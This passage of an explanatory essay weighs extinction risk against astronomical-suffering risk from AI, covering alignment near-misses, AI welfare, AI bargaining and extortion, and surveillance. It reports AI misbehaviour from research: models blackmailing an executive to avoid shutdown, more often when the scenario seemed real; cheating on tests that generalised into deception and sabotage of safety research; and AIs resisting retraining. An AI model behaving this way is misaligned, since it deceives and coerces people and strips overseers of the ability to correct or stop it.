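If the aligned future also contains 100 units of happiness and the others contain none, the programme adds 9.9 units of happiness. Anyone with an exchange rate below about 50 should then consider it worth funding. People with higher rates would want a safer form of alignment first.

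The result also depends on how far alignment research has advanced. Early progress might turn random goals into nearly human ones, and later progress might turn those near misses into successes. In the example, moving a tenth of a percentage point of probability from the near miss to the aligned future would remove almost one unit of suffering.

Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they try hard to avoid them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide is more cautious and says alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks, because it could lead to near misses, malevolent people could use aligned systems, and ordinary human values might permit great suffering among digital minds.

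### Evidence from language models

A small reversal of this kind happened at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model to produce text that human raters liked. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured text that people would rate badly. The output stayed fluent. Because the raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, the model soon wrote almost nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it finished.

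The Center on Long-Term Risk cites this as a low-stakes case of a near miss. It shows that a coding error can turn a detailed measure of what people want into a guide to what they don't want. But the model had no plans or power, and the researchers could correct the code and start again. The bug provides little evidence about how often such errors would survive testing in a more important system.

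Later experiments produced a similar change in behaviour without a reversed reward. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The retrained model gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Some answers recommended that AIs enslave humans. The broader change did not appear when users in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

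Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented it from developing these other behaviours. Earlier that year, OpenAI researchers had found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could undo the kind of change Betley and colleagues observed.

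These experiments support one part of the near-miss argument, because they show that a narrow change in training can shift a model from helpful towards malicious behaviour across many subjects. Models encounter both kinds of behaviour in the human writing they learn from. The experiments don't show that the models acquired a stable goal of causing suffering. Most of GPT-4o's answers in the test remained ordinary, and nobody gave the model a precise description of human values and then reversed it. The models were easy to repair, which is encouraging for systems that people still control, but such repairs would not help with an AI that could prevent people from retraining it.

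### Designs that fail less badly

Gloor recommends "worst-case AI safety", which favours the alignment methods least likely to fail in the worst ways. One example is making AI systems corrigible, so that people can correct them or switch them off. This gives people more time to notice a flawed goal, whether the flaw would cause extinction or suffering. Corrigibility offers less protection if the people in charge are cruel, because a corrigible AI would let them remove its moral constraints.

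Approval-directed systems would do what a human overseer would approve of after thinking for a very long time. Gloor thinks they would avoid more bad decisions than systems that rely on quick feedback. He also suggests first building an AI that has little effect on the world except to increase stability and prevent arms races. People could then delay fully specifying human values until they understood the task better.

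Yudkowsky proposes keeping AI designs far from what he calls hyperexistential risks, outcomes worse than an AI that quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. He first considers a decoy, in which designers add a rule that the worst possible event is someone writing a particular meaningless code on paper. If an error reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with these papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An enemy who wanted to threaten the AI would also threaten to produce these papers.

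The decoy would probably fail because the AI could work out that the papers are a danger only because its own goals mention them. It would then have a reason to leave the rule out of any successor it built, since without the rule nobody would bother to make the papers. Designers could instead choose an event that would sometimes happen anyway, but they would have to give it enough weight to work as a decoy without making the AI neglect everything else.

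Yudkowsky prefers that an early AI do limited tasks and avoid large effects that its operators have not approved. The AI would not contain a complete description of human values, or any information that distinguishes death from worse fates. People who labelled examples for it could mark both as "bad". Even if an error reversed its goals, the AI would have no way to identify the outcomes people fear most.

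This would do little to reduce extinction risk. Yudkowsky thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close in design to one that would destroy it, because it could do so if its internal limits failed. Far fewer designs would lead to the worst outcomes, so designers can stay further away from them. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of failing, one failure in a hundred causes 1,000 units of suffering, and every other failure causes 10. Failures then contribute about 2 units of expected suffering. Turning the worst failures into ordinary ones cuts this to 1 unit, although the chance of failure is still 10%.

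| Approach | Effect on extinction risk | Effect on s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Give an early AI all human values | Lower if it works | Lower if it works, but near misses become more likely |
| Make the AI correctable | Lower if people notice problems in time | Lower, unless cruel or careless people control it |
| Start with limited tasks and specify values later | Lower if the limits hold and nobody else rushes ahead | Lower, because people have more time to find mistakes |
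| Keep the design far from the worst outcomes | Little change | Lower |

Yudkowsky's 2017 proposal is harder to apply to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including descriptions of torture and arguments about which fates are worse than death. Designers can avoid making such distinctions part of a model's goals, but they can't easily keep the information out of the model. The experiments with insecure code suggest that training on one narrow task can change how a model uses what it already knows.

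The two groups still have much to gain from the same research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide argues that preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only part of the alignment problem, whereas reducing the chance of misalignment almost to zero would be very difficult. Gloor expects a fair number of alignment researchers to choose cautious approaches because the problem is unfamiliar and highly complex. He thinks the two groups could diverge more if they believed they had very little time left. Someone who mainly feared extinction might then take a chance on an incomplete description of human values, while someone who mainly feared astronomical suffering might prefer a system given less information about those values.

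### Safety measures and the welfare of AI systems

AI systems may also come to suffer, in some cases because of safety work. *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, 2025) examines this possibility. Safety researchers confine AI systems, monitor them, change their goals and shut them down. Researchers also deceive the systems, because many tests work only if a system doesn't know it is being tested. Doing these things to a person without consent would usually be wrong, and doing them to an AI system could be wrong too if it has interests of its own. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that near-future systems may have welfare, and that restricting their behaviour or training them through rewards, known as reinforcement learning, could harm them.

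Long, Sebo and Sims favour looking for projects that help with both safety and welfare. Research into how AI systems work internally could reveal dangerous plans as well as signs of distress. Successful alignment could also reduce the need for coercion, because a system that wanted to do its work would need less supervision. But Long told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect alignment to be that complete.

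Better treatment could also make AI systems harder to control. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that a conscious AI with an enjoyable life would have more reason to resist being shut down or changed. If people rewarded signs of unhappiness, AI systems might learn to display those signs whether or not they suffered. Measures against existential risk typically keep an AI's goals, resources and sense of its own worth under human control. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) studies how this control conflicts with the traits that would help an AI flourish.

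*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gives safety researchers a reason to study welfare even if they doubt that AI systems are conscious. If a system has internal states that work like distress or contentment, these will affect its behaviour. A system in a state like distress might behave differently under pressure, whatever its moral status.

*Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of experts, found little agreement about whether work on AI safety and work on AI welfare would help or hinder each other. One participant suggested giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The participant thought this could lower the risk of human extinction while improving AI welfare, and doubted that people would grant rights that required sacrifices from them unless they also benefited. Property rights might give an AI something to lose in a conflict, but they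 could also help it accumulate power.

Neglecting safety would not necessarily protect AI systems either. A comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* cites Carl Shulman's argument that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare than human control. An AI that took power and gave suffering no weight would have no reason to spare other digital minds. Concern about s-risks may therefore justify current safety tests that harm some of the systems involved, if the tests are likely to prevent such a takeover. The same concern would not justify controlling trillions of suffering digital workers indefinitely, because that would itself be an astronomical amount of suffering.

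Concern for AI welfare could raise extinction risk if people valued happy AI systems enough to let them replace humanity. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might take that risk in the hope of filling the universe with blissful AIs. They would be tempted because they value creating happiness, a motive that someone who cares only about preventing suffering doesn't share. For that person, it would be safer not to create any system that might suffer until people know how to tell whether it does. Waiting would also spare safety researchers the conflict between controlling a system and treating it well, unless another developer built one first.

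## Conflict and extortion among advanced AI systems

Even an AI that reliably pursues its makers' goals may have to share the world with AIs that have different goals. A war between two such systems could kill everyone on Earth, even if neither wants that. If one system badly wants to prevent suffering, the other may threaten to cause it as leverage. The same failure to agree can therefore lead to extinction, an s-risk, or both.

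Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* mentions conquests and sieges in which attackers tried to extort a surrender by promising to spare civilians from torture. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AIs or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* covers a wider range of dangers, dividing failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Its risk factors include unequal information and the inability to make binding commitments, both of which political scientists had already used to explain wars between states.

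### Why capable agents may fail to agree

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why wars happen when both sides would do better to agree in advance to the result they expect and avoid the losses of fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 units, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 15 units by fighting. War is then worth 45 units to A (60 − 15) and 25 to B (40 − 15), so both would prefer any division that gives A between 45 and 75 to war. Fearon shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, so a good explanation of war has to identify what stops rational leaders from reaching one.

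One obstacle is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to lie about it. Suppose A can't tell whether B is weak, as in the example, or strong enough to win 70% of the time. War against a strong B would be worth only 15 to A and 55 to B. If A demands 45, B accepts whether it is weak or strong. If A demands 75, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights. When A thinks B is 80% likely to be weak, the higher demand is worth 63 on average (0.80 × 75 + 0.20 × 15), more than the 45 from the lower demand, so a rational A makes it and accepts a 20% chance of war. A strong B can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

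A second obstacle is that a side may be unable to commit to an agreement. Suppose both sides know that B will soon have technology that would let it win 95% of wars. War would then be worth −10 to A, so B could demand everything. B would be willing to promise A a permanent 60 today, but nobody could enforce that promise, so A may prefer to fight now for an expected 45. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's explanations to the lead-up to advanced AI and describes this one as especially important. An AI might have the same reason to attack a rival that was rapidly improving itself.

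Fearon is less convinced that states fight because some prizes can't be divided, since states can usually trade concessions on other issues or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that these cases are commitment problems too. Drawing lots, for example, prevents war only if the loser accepts the result.

Agents can also agree on all the facts but disagree about what is fair. Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units of resources. One thinks shares should depend on what each contributed, the other thinks they should depend on how many people each represents, and each concludes that it deserves 60. Neither wants a reputation for accepting unfair offers, because that would attract more of them. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how two AIs could each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing that the other had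 done the same. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other to swerve or crash, so both have a reason to do it first.

A less rigid policy can protect an AI from exploitation at a lower risk of conflict. Suppose the AI thinks an equal split of 100 is fair, and its rival gets nothing if they fail to agree. If the AI accepts a demand for 60 only 80% of the time, the rival gets 48 on average and would do better to ask for 50. A rival that sincerely believed it deserved 60 might still insist, but the two would reach an agreement 80% of the time.

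### Whether better agents would find agreements

Optimists expect advanced AIs to overcome these obstacles. The AIs might inspect each other's code, which could reveal their strength and prove that a promise was binding. They could also settle a dispute with a war simulator that both trusted. In the territory example, a single draw from the simulator would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 15 more for each than a real war.

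Greater intelligence alone would not be enough to prevent conflict, because Fearon's explanations already assume that both sides are fully rational. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue in *Causes of War* that even if the two sides can write and enforce any contract they like, the best bargaining strategy may involve a calculated risk of war, and no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when they have different information about the balance of power. Code inspection would help only if an AI could show that it had disclosed everything, including any copies or weapons hidden elsewhere. The AI might refuse to disclose this because a rival could use the information to plan an attack.

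More capable agents could also do more damage when bargaining fails. If better bargaining cut the chance of war from 10% to 1%, but war became a hundred times as destructive, expected destruction would rise tenfold.

### When extortion pays

Extortion means threatening to do what the target finds bad, at a cost to oneself, in order to make the target yield. Let *y* be the chance that the target yields, *D* what the threatener gains if it does, and *c* the cost of carrying out the threat if it doesn't. For a threatener that always keeps its word,

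expected gain from a threat = *y* × *D* − (1 − *y*) × *c*

The threat is worth making when *y* × *D* exceeds (1 − *y*) × *c*, which means *y* must exceed *c*/(*D* + *c*). If *D* is 10 and *c* is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If *c* falls to 0.1, the threshold drops to about 1%. Threats of suffering could come to require very few resources if software can suffer, because a threatener could copy its victims as often as it liked.

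Human blackmailers often have trouble making people believe them, since carrying out a threat after a refusal would leave them worse off. An AI that could prove it had bound itself in advance to carry out its threat wouldn't have this problem, so the technology that makes promises credible could also make extortion credible. An AI that enjoyed revenge might not need to bind itself, because it would benefit from carrying out a threat and so would gain from making one however unlikely the target was to yield. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in its guide that AIs might develop vengeful motives through selection pressures like those that produced them in humans.

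A target can deter calculating threateners by keeping *y* below the threshold. Suppose that 100 rivals could each make a threat with *D* at 10 and *c* at 1. If the target yields half the time, all 100 threaten it and on average 50 carry out their threats. If it yields only 5% of the time, perhaps four still threaten it, because they misjudge it or bound themselves before they learned its policy, and on average 3.8 carry out their threats. Yielding less often prevents about 92% of the harm, but each remaining threat ends in harm 95% of the time instead of 50%.

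The remaining threats may also be more severe, because a rival can try to sway a stubborn target by threatening something worse. In this example, refusing to yield would increase total harm if the remaining threats were more than about 13 times as harmful as the original ones.

A policy of refusing to give in to extortion also requires a workable definition of extortion. An AI that ignored every threat would ignore courts' threats to punish criminals and countries' threats to retaliate if attacked. In a dispute over fair shares, each side may see its own refusal to cooperate as legitimate and the other's as extortion.

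### Why an AI with human values is a target

A threatener bases its threats on what its target cares about. An AI that cares only about paperclips would yield to a rival that threatened to destroy paperclips, and carrying out that threat would hurt nobody. To pressure an AI that shares human values, the rival would threaten torture or death. An AI built mainly to prevent suffering might be an even better target, since it would give up more to prevent a given amount of it.

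This affects the suffering-focused case for alignment. In the earlier example, an aligned future contained 2 units of suffering and a future under an indifferent AI contained 10. Suppose an aligned AI also faces a one-in-1,000 chance that a rival carries out a threat causing 10,000 units. The aligned future then contains 12 expected units, more than the indifferent AI's 10. Alignment reduces expected suffering in this example only if the chance that such a threat is carried out is below one in 1,250, so the case for it may depend on whether people can also protect aligned AIs from extortion.

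### Surrogate goals

In 2017 Baumann proposed a way to make threats harmless without changing who wins. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal by making it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

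Suppose the agent yields 40% of the time. If Bob leaves the market, he loses 10 units and Alice gains 10. He would lose 50 from the advertisements, and Alice would lose 1 by carrying out either threat. Without the surrogate goal, Bob expects to lose 34 units (0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 50). With it, he expects to lose 4. Alice expects to gain 3.4 in both cases, so she has no reason to object to the surrogate goal, though she might object if Bob's agent refused all threats. Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong his bargaining position is, as he would before offering her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

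The method works only if Alice believes that the agent really cares about burned money and understands the arrangement well enough to use it. The surrogate threat should also take the same resources from her as the original one, but if it does and the agent responds to both in the same way, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could make his agent care slightly more about the surrogate, or yield less often to the original threat. But an agent that yields less often to original threats may do worse against someone who fails to notice the surrogate goal.

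*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) examines what happens when only the threatener knows how much it would lose, for instance in reputation, by carrying out each threat. Suppose a rival would lose 3 units by torturing someone, because others would retaliate, but only 1 by carrying out the surrogate threat of destroying its own resources. If it gains 10 when the target yields, threatening torture is worthwhile only if the target yields more than 23% of the time, while the surrogate threat is worthwhile above 9%. A target that yields 15% of the time would therefore attract threats only after adopting the surrogate goal. If the rival would instead lose more by carrying out the surrogate threat, it might keep threatening torture. Designers would have to balance these two risks without knowing how much the rival would lose from each threat.

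### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if it does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't have to agree on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates it with a version of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player never concedes, because swerving is always better for them. Agreeing to swerve might not work, because a player who expects to win by daring would get 3 instead of 5.

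Instead, both players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their choices at the same time, and follow a binding agreement about what to do next. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second really concedes and the first gives back 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they really crash or both swerve. The table lists the first player's payoff first.

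| Choices | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives keep the same structure, and someone who would have dared in the original game should write "dare" in the new one. Whatever they choose, neither does worse than before, and at least one does better. But the agreement doesn't eliminate conflict, because the lottery has to end in a real crash about 42% of the time to give each player an average of −2.

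The argument assumes that the players can make binding commitments, that they never choose plainly irrational moves, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the last assumption formally and studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards. Some comparisons between games still require predicting how people will play, such as the choice in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) between having Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving each of them $5.

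Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how outsiders could help. In ordinary Chicken with the payoffs above, a crash gives the players a total of −18, while every other outcome gives them 6. The players could commit never to actually crash. If both wrote "dare", they would instead choose a harmless outcome and pay 24 units to an outside investor, leaving each with −9, the same as in a crash. They would sell the right to this payment in advance and share the proceeds. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 24 × 1/36, or two thirds of a unit.

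This turns a destructive conflict into a financial loss, which would be a great improvement over a war or a carried-out threat of torture. But the players must be able to make the payment, the investor must be unable to influence their choices, and the sale price must stay hidden until they have chosen. Such an investor may be hard to find if the players are the most powerful systems in the world.

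### Conditional commitments and transparency

AIs might be able to write improvements of this kind into their own programs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents whose programs can respond to each other's programs. They propose a form of renegotiation in which each program first computes the default outcome. If that outcome would be wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, the programs replace it with one that is better for both agents.

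In the dispute over 100 units, each AI could keep its demand for 60 but add a clause that replaces a real war with a simulated one if the other AI's program has the same clause. Against a rival without the clause, the AI would behave exactly as before, so it gains protection without becoming easier to exploit. It has to add the clause before it locks in any commitment that rules out renegotiation. For that reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk wants cooperative conditional commitments to develop faster than aggressive ones.

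The parties may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe improvements much more common and increased the average gain. But payments tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because each side could try to claim more of the gain. If the players can't agree, they can return to the original game, so failure need not leave them worse off unless one has already bound itself to hold out.

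Most of these remedies require some transparency, which can also make conflict more likely. AIs that monitor each other might notice preparations for a dangerous commitment in time to object. But an AI has little reason to commit itself to an aggressive course if its rival can't see the commitment. Being able to inspect another AI's code may therefore encourage aggressive commitments as well as cooperative ones, and transparency's effect on conflict depends largely on which kind the AIs learn to make first.

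### Experiments with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. This is some evidence that capable systems will not bargain well by default, but there were few games and the models may have treated them as fiction.

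In June 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would make threats themselves by giving 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, and about 7% of the time when it wrote that it was probably a test. Models can evidently find and use information to threaten a person, although the threat here was to reveal an affair, not to cause large-scale suffering.

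Oesterheld and colleagues studied models as the targets of threats, using older models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario. A successful surrogate goal would make a model give in to the burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

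Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Two other approaches came much closer to the desired behaviour. One was to train GPT-3.5 on suitable responses. The other was to split the task into three separate requests, in which the model checked for a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without access to the original. Separating the steps matters because the model might be less inclined to yield if its prompt showed that the threat was harmless.

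A model with a surrogate goal should not start protecting money in general, for instance by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested this on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, while the trained models changed theirs by about 9%. The three-step method was less reliable with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

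These results show that designers can get a language model to respond roughly as intended in simple cases. The experiment had no threatener that could adapt, so it didn't test whether one would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat. The default behaviour was also partly artificial, because the researchers had to add instructions to get varied and sensible responses. Without them, some models tended to refuse every threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats. In a real dispute, the target might also have many possible replies besides yielding or refusing, which would make it harder to match each reply to a surrogate threat with a reply to the original.

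### Where the two aims part

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers more cooperative AI systems robustly valuable to everyone who wants to shape the long-run future. Preventing wars between AIs should lower both extinction risk and s-risk in most cases. But a safe Pareto improvement only ensures that the parties to it are no worse off. Two AIs that didn't care about people could avoid a destructive war by dividing the Earth between them, even though humanity might have been safer while they kept each other in check. They could also agree to run vast numbers of suffering workers. Both would be forms of the collusion the Cooperative AI Foundation warns about. The two groups therefore share an interest in making AIs cooperate on behalf of people and other sentient beings, as well as with each other.

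They are more likely to disagree about when to give in. Suppose a rival threatens a war that would add five percentage points to the chance of extinction, and yielding would remove that danger. Yielding would also encourage other rivals to make threats, adding 1 unit of expected suffering from the threats they carried out. As in an earlier example, a surviving future contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, so survival is worth having at exchange rates below 20. At an exchange rate of *x*, yielding is worth

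0.05 × (100 − 5*x*) − *x* = 5 − 1.25*x*

A person should yield if *x* is below 4 and refuse if it is higher. People with rates between 4 and 20 would therefore accept a greater risk of extinction to avoid rewarding threats, even though they think survival is good. Surrogate goals could narrow this disagreement. If they deflected nine tenths of the later threats onto something harmless, yielding would add only 0.1 units of suffering and would be the better choice for anyone whose rate is below about 14.

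## Surveillance and concentrated power as protection against extinction

Wars and threats of mass destruction are possible partly because no authority can stop every government and individual from resorting to them. Such an authority might prevent human extinction, but it might also become a dictatorship that nobody could remove. According to the online essay *Singleton*, a single world government would reduce most of the largest risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, but a stable tyranny with modern surveillance would itself be an existential risk.

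### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful ones). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines that in 1933 a physicist had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long or confiscated all the materials, and some people would have used it. Bostrom thinks humanity was simply lucky that real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

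Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably prevent serious crimes, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom distinguishes four types of dangerous technology.

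| Type | Source of the danger | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use it destructively | Weapons that let whoever strikes first win safely | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people benefit from small harmful acts that add up to disaster | Much worse global warming | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
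| 0 | Ordinary use carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More research first, if nobody else rushes ahead |

Bostrom considers other responses too weak. Stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Delaying dangerous inventions while speeding up protective ones would buy time, but some weapons may have no good defence. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the type 1 danger by only 5% or 10%, because a new weapon might need anywhere from one willing user to hundreds.

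The policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each tried once to release a virus that could kill billions, police who stopped 99.9% of the attempts would miss about eight. For the police to have a 90% chance of stopping all 8,000, each attempt could have at most a 1 in 76,000 chance of getting past them.

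The hypothesis also covers disasters short of extinction. Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population, or if it cuts world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Rodriguez's work on collapse suggests that humanity would probably recover from many such events. A measure that prevented most of them could therefore save billions of lives but lower extinction risk only slightly. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

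### The high-tech panopticon

To illustrate very effective policing, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag carries cameras and microphones, and AI software interprets the recordings in real time. If something looks suspicious, a human officer checks the recording and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

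Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world economic output if it cost around $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall, not an estimate of the current cost. He thinks the system could pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

Policing within countries would not be enough. Someone could build the weapon in a single state that refused to monitor its citizens, and better control at home would not stop states from attacking each other. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very effective at taxing and conscripting their people. He therefore thinks general protection would also require a global authority able to settle the most dangerous disputes. On his argument, one dominant superpower could fill that role, even if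 its methods were not fully legitimate.

He also warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that people who know the authorities record everything may become afraid to say anything unusual. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, that government might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better system. Even a surveillance network on standby would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

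Bostrom gives two reasons why building a surveillance system might still be worth the risk. First, a dangerous discovery could leave only days or hours to respond, which is too little time to build one. Second, a careful project begun in calm conditions might prevent a more oppressive one begun in a crisis. He expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He says little in the paper about the arguments against surveillance and does not give an overall verdict. He later told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

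Critics question both the danger and the use of mass surveillance to prevent it. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is reassuring about weapons that destroy one city at a time, because eight attackers would do far less damage than 8,000, but less so about a virus that one person could release. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that real governments would probably misuse mass surveillance, and that very good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could also stop such a virus. These defences would have to be ready in time, but a government could not easily use them to silence its opponents.

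### Why dictatorships have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examines the opposite danger in a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He concludes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last longer because their weak point was succession. Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threats and ruled until they died, but their successors were less willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for totalitarian policies. Many senior officials had lost faith in the system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, as North Korea does, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become easy to overthrow.

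A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours and no rivals to keep up with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that national governments now compete for investment and workers, which limits how badly they can govern. Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically but fears it could decay into a dictatorship. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian world government than the present system does. Caplan answered that if the democratic government failed, no free country would be left outside it.

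Caplan doubts that better surveillance of ordinary citizens would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because later Soviet leaders kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about brain scans that could expose doubters within the ruling party, genetic selection for obedience, and medicine that keeps a leader alive indefinitely. If he is right, Bostrom's global authority is more dangerous than the cameras it would use, unless those cameras let the ruler identify every official with private doubts.

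The economist Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He says these figures are guesses, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on political centralisation. They also imply that he gives world government a chance of at most 20%, since a higher chance would push his overall estimate above 5%.

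### How AI could make a regime permanent

AI could solve the succession problem without keeping a dictator alive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly and to run institutions that pursued those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

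*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that its officials' loyalties never changed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that AI could also let a government control a population without enlisting millions of citizens, any of whom might refuse an order. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), states have had to consider people's interests partly because states needed people, and a state run and supported by AI would lose that reason. This could happen without a coup, as AI slowly took over the work of the economy and government.

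*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Punishment does not deter AI agents and patriotism does not motivate them, so if a regime cannot align them with its aims, they may break its laws or undermine it. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do*, a discussion of ways to improve the long-term future, objected instead that rulers who fix their values forever will lose to rivals who can still adapt. That is plausible for competing states, but a world government would have no such rivals.

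People disagree about loyal AI largely because they disagree about alignment. If AI systems remain unpredictable, a permanent dictatorship is harder to build, but humans are more likely to lose control of AI. If alignment works, the risk of extinction falls, but a perfectly loyal AI workforce becomes possible for a dictator.

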